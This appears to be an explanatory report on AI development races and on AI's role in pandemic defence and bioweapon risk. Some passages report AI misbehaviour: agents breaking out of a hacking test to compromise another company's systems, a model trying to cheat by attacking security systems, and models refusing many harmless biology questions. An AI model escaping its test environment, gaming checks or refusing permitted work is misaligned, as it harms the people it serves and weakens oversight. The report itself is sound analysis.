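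The benefit of waiting depends mostly on how quickly safety researchers learn. In the main case, a year of their work removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If they learned nothing, delay would only mean living with dangerous AI for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, which gives the laboratories a reason to wait, and that the rule can impose a very long delay. If the rule could add at most 12 months, it could reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47%, which is still far below 75% but far above 5.8%.

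The contest for the prize explains much of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but it is not always the larger cause. The other cause is that laboratories ignore some of the harm they do. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If laboratories already count the danger their own research adds for everyone, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does will also chase the prize harder. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%, or 44% in the version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

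Open publication would remove both causes. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, they would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the prize by working faster. Each laboratory's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the pace that was best for one laboratory would also be best for the group. In the model, total research then falls to the level of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

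Publication would work less well in practice. A laboratory that published six months late would have a six-month head start, and one that kept some research private could still hope to win. Foreign rivals would also read the papers. Gan's calculation mainly covers catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, so it leaves out the risk that people might use published findings to build weapons.

A single laboratory that slows down can reduce the risk much less than a common rule can. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. More safety research helps, but the laboratories respond by speeding up. When all three spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.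 For the same reason, Gan expects that audits like those in September's White House Accord could lower the risk but wouldn't slow the race.

UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the business each laboratory keeps anyway, rivals may even speed up when one of them slows down slightly.

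### When rivals can hold back without a rule

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

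Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If only one firm speeds up, its profits grow faster by (1 − g) × α. What happens depends on how the danger from racing compares with these two numbers:

- If the danger is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race. Speed is worth the risk even if the rival matches it.
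- If the danger is between the two numbers, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- If the danger is above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last but racing cannot. The leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With an α of 2, a β of 1 and a g of 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets 0.340 on Fudenberg and Koh's scale, compared with 0.345 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race, so each mostly needs a reason to believe the other will slow down.

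In the simplest version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the danger is constant once AI outruns safety, more hostility makes it easier for the two firms to sustain a truce. Increasing β, which measures how much a rival's progress hurts, lowers the first boundary and leaves the second where it was. A firm that races can provoke its rival to race as well, and the more painful that is, the more attractive a truce becomes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more enmity never makes the race safer. The teams there make one choice and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so enmity only adds to the temptation to overtake.

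Rivalry can still be dangerous, because it can also raise the reward for getting ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives an example in which two firms divide a market according to whose technology is better. When their relative position has no effect on their shares, they stop developing by the time the danger reaches 0.3. When it has a strong effect, they may continue until the danger reaches 0.8. A company that suffers from its rival's progress has a reason to want a truce, but it also has a reason to break the truce if it can take its rival's customers by moving first.

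### Is it better to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues reached the uncomfortable conclusion that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
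| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities have to plan for an average rival. When all capabilities are public, some teams find they are almost level with the leader. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

Even in this model, going from private to public knowledge of capabilities isn't always harmful. When µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78% if two teams know only their own capabilities, and 67% if all capabilities are public. Capability matters so little in this case that almost every team takes large risks when it doesn't know its rival's capability, and some teams become more cautious when they learn that they are well ahead.

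*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team with even a slight lead is certain to win. In a real technology race, a slightly weaker team can get lucky or pick a better method. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) added this kind of luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that the harm from public knowledge of capabilities depends heavily on the original assumption. States that learn they are close together cut corners, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the second effect is stronger, and making capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to guess about its rival.

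The race also becomes more dangerous if we drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, because the loser's precautions then matter too. The loser is usually the weaker state, which takes greater risks, and each state is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms need to know what a rival is doing, rather than how talented it is. In one version of the setup, each firm can see only the models its rival has released, which lag behind the ones the rival uses internally. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead that its rival may never close. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing can survive a short lag but usually not a long one. Companies could therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator see their internal progress.

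The models conflict less than they seem to. A company has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is level with it, but a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has slowed down. An evaluator could try to provide mainly the second kind of information, by confirming that each company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how their best unreleased AI systems compare.

Even this can go wrong when the firms barely trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can stop for good, but each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time. But when the delay is shorter, a firm also loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first, and if both wait, neither stops.

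Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With time measured in years, the firms can stop together if news that one has stopped would take more than about 28 months on average to reach the other, since waiting for it would be too dangerous. If the news takes between 7 and 28 months, they wait for each other and race to disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, it is worth stopping first and relying on the rival to respond quickly. The exact figures mean little, but in a case like this, inspections that sped up the news only slightly could do more harm than good.

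## Do competing developers in fact cut back on safety?

Race models assume that a developer with a close rival will trade safety for speed. Competition has clearly weakened some leading companies' safety commitments. It is harder to tell whether it has also weakened their safety practices, because outsiders see little of how companies train and test their models, and some of what they can see suggests otherwise.

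### A race for two pounds

The most direct test so far is an experiment that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 are included in the main analysis. Players competed in pairs, each running an imaginary company racing to develop a technology.

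Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the players split them if they tied.

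Unsafe moves could backfire, but only on a player who won or tied. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points from the race, depending on which group they were in. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. For a game of nine rounds, which is the average length, the rules give these expected earnings:

| | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
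|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, if both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who makes none | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Players therefore have a strong temptation to play Unsafe even in the 90% group. Two players who are always reckless do terribly there, but a player who makes one Unsafe move against a careful rival wins the race at little risk and leaves the rival with about 9 points.

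Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, roughly 56% of the time. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more often at the higher risk. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, also didn't predict how often they played Unsafe, though the researchers had expected it to.

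They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In the main regressions, which adjust for nationality, age and sex, the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In the simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 70%. In a model that gives each pair its own baseline, however, the effect was much smaller and just missed significance (p = 0.057).

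The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had played Safe in a round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

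Every player in the experiment had a rival and a chance of winning the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han had no comparison group without rivals, so they could show how people behave while competing, but not that competition made them less careful. The rules also made unsafe development faster, so the experiment didn't test whether unsafe development is faster for real AI.

The risk also fell only on the player who took it, and a player who had fallen behind could play Unsafe with almost no risk, because they would face it only if they caught up. A real laboratory can cause a disaster even while it trails its rivals, and that disaster can harm careful laboratories too. It is hard to say how sharing the risk would have changed the results. Some people might be more careful if they could also ruin a stranger, while others might see less point in being careful if the stranger could ruin them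 anyway.

Laboratories also have boards, regulators and reputations, and much more than £2 at stake. The experiment gives some reason to think that people act recklessly when others do, but its setting is very different from a decision about training a frontier model.

### What companies promise

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they would then require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the change that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

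Under the conditions OpenAI set, it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The idea is that a second dangerous model adds little danger once the first is available. This is plausible for misuse, since someone who can already get one company's model to help with a weapon gains little from another's. It is less plausible for loss of control, because every poorly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong. The conditions are fairly strict, but a company under pressure would judge for itself whether it had met most of them.

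The clause doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival. Some of what OpenAI loosened that month didn't concern rivals. According to Fortune (2025), the company also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped a commitment to pause training. Under the original policy of September 2023, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still recommends strict precautions for the whole industry, but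 says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What Anthropic now promises depends partly on its competitors. The promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
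- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which the formal models predict is the most dangerous. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A single careless competitor also cancels the second promise, even if all the others are careful.

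Anthropic has been open about the role of competition. Semafor reports that one of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic also had reasons that don't depend on rivals. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for models not yet built, and Anthropic came to think such lists were "overly rigid". In 2024 it had already conceded that the science of testing was too immature to say exactly how large a safety margin to leave before a dangerous threshold. But competition better explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, since a company could replace a rigid list of controls with a flexible one and still promise to stop if it failed to meet them.

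Even then, Anthropic was responding to a race it expected. It writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company that simply wanted to escape a burdensome promise could give the same explanation, so a little suspicion is reasonable.

The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, show the full versions to at least 200 employees, and, for its most capable models, let outside experts publish their disagreements. These duties make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't require it to stop.

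The revision also makes future promises less believable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a company can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to go slower itself. A rival that watched Anthropic withdraw its best-known commitment will want a stronger guarantee than a company policy next time.

### Less time for testing

A company could formally keep all its safety promises and still rush its tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Competition is an obvious possible cause, because OpenAI had far more serious rivals by 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4.

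But OpenAI was also automating its tests so that it could run them more often. An automated test can do in a day what once took a team weeks, so a shorter review is not always worse. A shorter review may still miss dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for. People tend to discover these by spending time with a model.

Anthropic gave a different reason for changing its schedule. Its first policy required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended this to six months, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. This is believable, but the longer interval also suits a company that wants to move quickly. Without knowing how many dangerous behaviours testers found under each schedule, we can't tell whether either company's testing got better or worse.

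### When OpenAI slowed down

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from August 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

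According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and moved risky work into more isolated computer systems. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

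The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the critical level and said that its safeguards were now good enough for release. One test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

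OpenAI delayed Astra, a model its competitors would have wanted. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own framework required the delay. So a voluntary framework can restrain a company even in a fierce race. The delay may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

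There were other pressures too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news report on the US congressman's website, mentions security incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and growing efforts in Congress to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company in that position might slow down to avoid something worse, and it would have less reason to fear losing its place if its rivals were having similar trouble.

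*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) collected further explanations from cynics. The laboratories might have wanted to shut out competitors, or to control their spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run out of computing power. The last explanation fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to use so much computing power on monitoring. The other two are harder to rule out, but Siegler also thought the laboratories might truly be frightened by what they were seeing.

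The danger was also unusually easy to see. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI would have borne much of the blame for another break-in. That risk is closer to the private risk in Fernández Domingos and Han's game than to the shared disaster in most race models. A company that slows down after an embarrassing accident may not slow down for a danger that has never happened and would mostly hurt other people.

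### When safety helps a company compete

Customers want some kinds of safety, although *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that safety never helps a team win. A business that lets an AI agent work on its computers needs the agent to stay within set limits, and OpenAI advertised this as one of Astra's strengths. Other precautions annoy customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their systems against hackers.

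The market therefore rewards some kinds of safety work much more than others. Customers will pay to avoid failures that would hurt them, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would hurt everyone, particularly if a cheaper model does the same job.

Companies also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. None of them had to, which suggests that being seen as the careless one harms a company. Similar frameworks later became part of the law, as *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) also discusses. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) was publishing a separate document to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. A company that abandoned the practice altogether would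 now break the law in some places, whatever its rivals did.

But developers can copy a rival's safety framework more easily than they can match a delay. Anthropic's promise to pause was the most demanding part of its framework, and Anthropic gave it up, partly because other developers had not made the same commitment.

Rivals also sometimes work together on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results. OpenAI is now working with other companies on a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. One of them, METR, had also just used internal data to assess the pace of Anthropic's research.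 An evaluator with access to several laboratories can compare their precautions directly, which neither customers nor rivals can do.

### What experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers. The study ran from September to November 2025.

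One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race release unsafe systems. The experts rated its expected severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, where a catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold, and both are far below human extinction.

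These figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than most of their colleagues, and each expert rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do. When everyone on the panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular answers. The survey also defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so it didn't test whether races have that effect.

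The experts thought that practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies would reduce the chance of catastrophe from this risk to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk on the list. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, legal liability and compulsory insurance as ways to make developers pay for harms that currently fall on the public. If insurers charged careless laboratories more, those laboratories would have a reason to be careful whatever their rivals did. But the researchers describe such mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent", so developers currently feel little of that pressure.

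## Can AI reduce the risk of pandemics and biological weapons?

AI can help at nearly every stage of defence against pandemics, from catching suspicious DNA orders to designing vaccines. So far it has helped most with work that people do on computers, and least with clinical trials, factories and protective equipment. AI can also help attackers, which matters because most people who estimate existential risk think engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than natural ones.

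### Screening DNA orders

A scientist who wants to study a protein can order from a company the DNA that encodes it and receive it within days. Many of these companies first use software to compare the order with the genes of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. This is a good place to stop an attack, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into genetic material.

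AI has opened a gap in this defence. Design software can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, working with DNA manufacturers and makers of screening software, tested DNA screening tools in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used freely available software to design roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made no toxins. The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. One tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted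 Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025).

The makers of three of the tools then updated them. Ticong reports that average detection rose to 72% of all the variants. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that it reached 97% among the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work. Many of the variants that still escaped detection probably wouldn't fold into the right shape, which makes the 72% less worrying. The 3% that escaped among the likelier variants are harder to dismiss, although nobody knows how many of them would have worked.

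*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test, in which the tools saw only short pieces of the rewritten sequences. Two of the four tools still performed well, and the others improved after upgrades. Laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that today's design software has trouble changing a protein beyond recognition while keeping it working. If future software can do this, tools that look for familiar sequences will stop being useful. Researchers have begun to build tools that instead predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use.

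In *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI to improve faster at creating something deadly than at detecting its components. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, says that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. This offers some reassurance, but the record comes from a time when few people could have designed such a protein.

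Companies that don't screen their orders are probably a bigger problem than the variants that escape good software. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that a government laboratory has tested. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA. However, it leaves out private buyers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening.

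Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the same standards. Widespread screening is still far off. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, would count it as a victory if more than 80% of suppliers screened both orders and customers by 2030.

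AI could help by making it cheaper to check orders for DNA from dangerous pathogens. Many legitimate scientists need this DNA, so somebody has to find out who is ordering it and why. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to these checks. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has also shown it can put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. An attacker would presumably use software that adds no watermark, so watermarks are more likely to speed up honest orders than to catch dishonest ones.

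### Finding an outbreak early

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Ordinary medical tests look for diseases that doctors already suspect. Almost everything in the sample is harmless, but AI could help pick out the few fragments that come from dangerous pathogens. In January 2025, researchers released METAGENE-1, a model they had trained for this purpose on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic material from wastewater. It did well on stored samples, but detecting a real outbreak in time to raise the alarm is harder.

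Detecting an outbreak a few weeks earlier can prevent most of its cases. Suppose one person catches a new virus, and the number of cases then doubles every 5 days. After 100 days, or 20 doublings, there are 2²⁰ cases, just over a million. If health authorities detect the outbreak 20 days earlier, and therefore stop its growth 20 days earlier, they prevent four doublings, which leaves one-sixteenth as many cases.

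A weaker response gains less from early detection:

| What the response achieves | Cases by day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,050,000 |
| It stops growth on day 80 | 66,000 |
| It stops growth on day 60 | 4,100 |
| It slows doubling to every 10 days, starting on day 60 | 66,000 |
| It slows doubling to every 10 days, starting on day 40 | 16,000 |

If the response only slows the doubling, starting 20 days earlier cuts cases by a factor of 4 instead of 16. Real outbreaks also slow on their own as people become frightened or immune, so these numbers are unlikely to be exact.

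Early warning helps only if people act on it. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news reports and other data for signs of disease, alerted its clients to the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. The World Health Organization didn't declare an international emergency until January 30, and many governments waited several more weeks to respond. If cases double every 5 days, a month's delay means 64 times as many cases.

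More ambitious uses of AI for surveillance are still mostly proposals. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its technology priorities and called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues at the think tank RAND also proposed better early-warning systems in *Infinite Potential* (2026), after running exercises on how the American government might cope with AGI.

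### Designing vaccines, antibodies and drugs

Designing a treatment often starts with finding a molecule that sticks to part of the pathogen. Antibodies do this naturally, and AI can now design small proteins that do it too. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have made such "binders" against influenza and the virus that causes Covid-19. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude model had successfully designed binders against 14 targets.

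These are laboratory results. A binder still has to reach the right part of the body, last long enough to work, and avoid harming the patient, and many promising molecules fail at these later stages. But South Korea approved a computer-designed Covid-19 vaccine, SKYCovione, in June 2022. Scientists had designed the protein particles it is built on with software older than today's generative AI.

Faster design would save little time in an emergency. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine about two days later. American regulators authorised it on December 18. Testing and production took up almost all of the eleven months in between. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the vaccine would have arrived about two days sooner. In the example above, two days make a difference of a factor of about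 1.3.

Better vaccine and drug design could help much more before an outbreak begins. If AI helped scientists make a vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses, doctors could test it and governments could stockpile it before it was needed. AI might also find drugs for diseases that have none because human designers have failed. The benefit would be large even if trials took as long as they do now.

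### Trials and manufacture

Vaccine trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait for enough unvaccinated volunteers to fall ill to show that the vaccine works, and for side effects to appear. Even a brilliant AI can't make side effects appear sooner. It can choose better candidate vaccines, so that fewer trials fail, and it can help recruit volunteers and prepare paperwork.

AI might also let researchers skip some experiments by predicting their results. OpenAI has begun to measure this ability with a test called Bio-Probe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the test, in which the model reads about an unpublished experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The test uses only 21 results from seven academics, and predicting a laboratory result is very different from predicting whether a vaccine is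 safe in millions of people.

Good organisation can save more time than any of this. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It was fast because it used an existing drug, required doctors to collect very little data and ran in hospitals across the country. Governments can prepare trials like this in advance, with or without strong AI. They may need to, since Amodei expects AI to design more drugs than the regulatory system could otherwise handle.

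Manufacturing also limits how much AI can help. AI can help a manufacturer find faults or get more vaccine from each batch, but it can't make up for a lack of factories. Strong AI with capable robots might eventually build factories much faster. For now, a country's supply of vaccine in the first months of a pandemic depends mainly on the equipment, ingredients and trained staff it already has.

### Masks and clean air

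Unlike vaccines, physical protection works without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles, and its filtering doesn't depend on whether a virus is natural or engineered. Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce how much virus people breathe in indoors. If such measures slowed the example outbreak from the start, so that cases doubled every 10 days instead of every 5, there would be about 1,000 cases on day 100 instead of a million.

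AI adds least to protective equipment. It might design a cheaper filter or a more comfortable mask, but good masks and filters already exist. Hospitals and essential workers need stockpiles of them, and somebody has to pay for those. People can therefore build one of the broadest defences without strong AI, which is encouraging if strong AI is a long way off and also weakens the case for hurrying to build it.

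### How much AI helps attackers

The knowledge that makes AI useful to vaccine designers can also make it useful to an attacker. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza but that somebody could misuse to help a virus infect people.

AI models can now answer many difficult questions about practical virology. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The tested version lacked some of the usual safeguards, and the score excludes questions it refused to answer, so the result reflects the model's knowledge rather than what the public could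 get from it. The model was only slightly better than its predecessor on this test, and worse on some others.

AI also helps novices, at least with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI working alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of it.

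Laboratory work is harder to teach. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which beginners attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Few completed the whole sequence, and those with AI didn't do so significantly more often than those with only the internet. Skills such as keeping cells alive depend partly on practice, which a chatbot can't supply. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may not hold for the much stronger ones available now.

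Some evidence also comes from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such work is meant to prevent a pandemic or cause one. Anthropic linked the cases to "state actors of concern" but did not think they showed that an AI-assisted attack was imminent. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), none of the cases involved its most capable models.

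Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". That fits the evidence reasonably well, though the situation is changing. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, argues in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that test scores fall far short of an estimate of real danger. Someone using a high-scoring model still needs equipment, materials and patience. A failed trial with beginners is also weak evidence about whether AI could help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

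When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections against helping with biological and other weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution and said the model's improving test results had made the danger harder to rule out. Its newer models limit help with biological research more broadly, and the general public can't use the most capable one for protein design.

These restrictions also hinder defenders. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to both hazardous and harmless biology questions. One Anthropic model at first answered only about 37% of the harmless questions, and about 57% after a change in early November. A vaccine researcher could lose a lot of time using a model like that. Companies can reduce this problem by giving verified scientists fuller access, but then they have to decide which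 scientists to trust.

### Does attack outpace defence?

Attackers have some advantages, since they need only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to prepare for every plausible one. Attackers also don't need a safety trial, a regulator's approval or billions of doses, so design is a larger part of their work. If AI makes design ten times faster for both sides, attackers may gain more.

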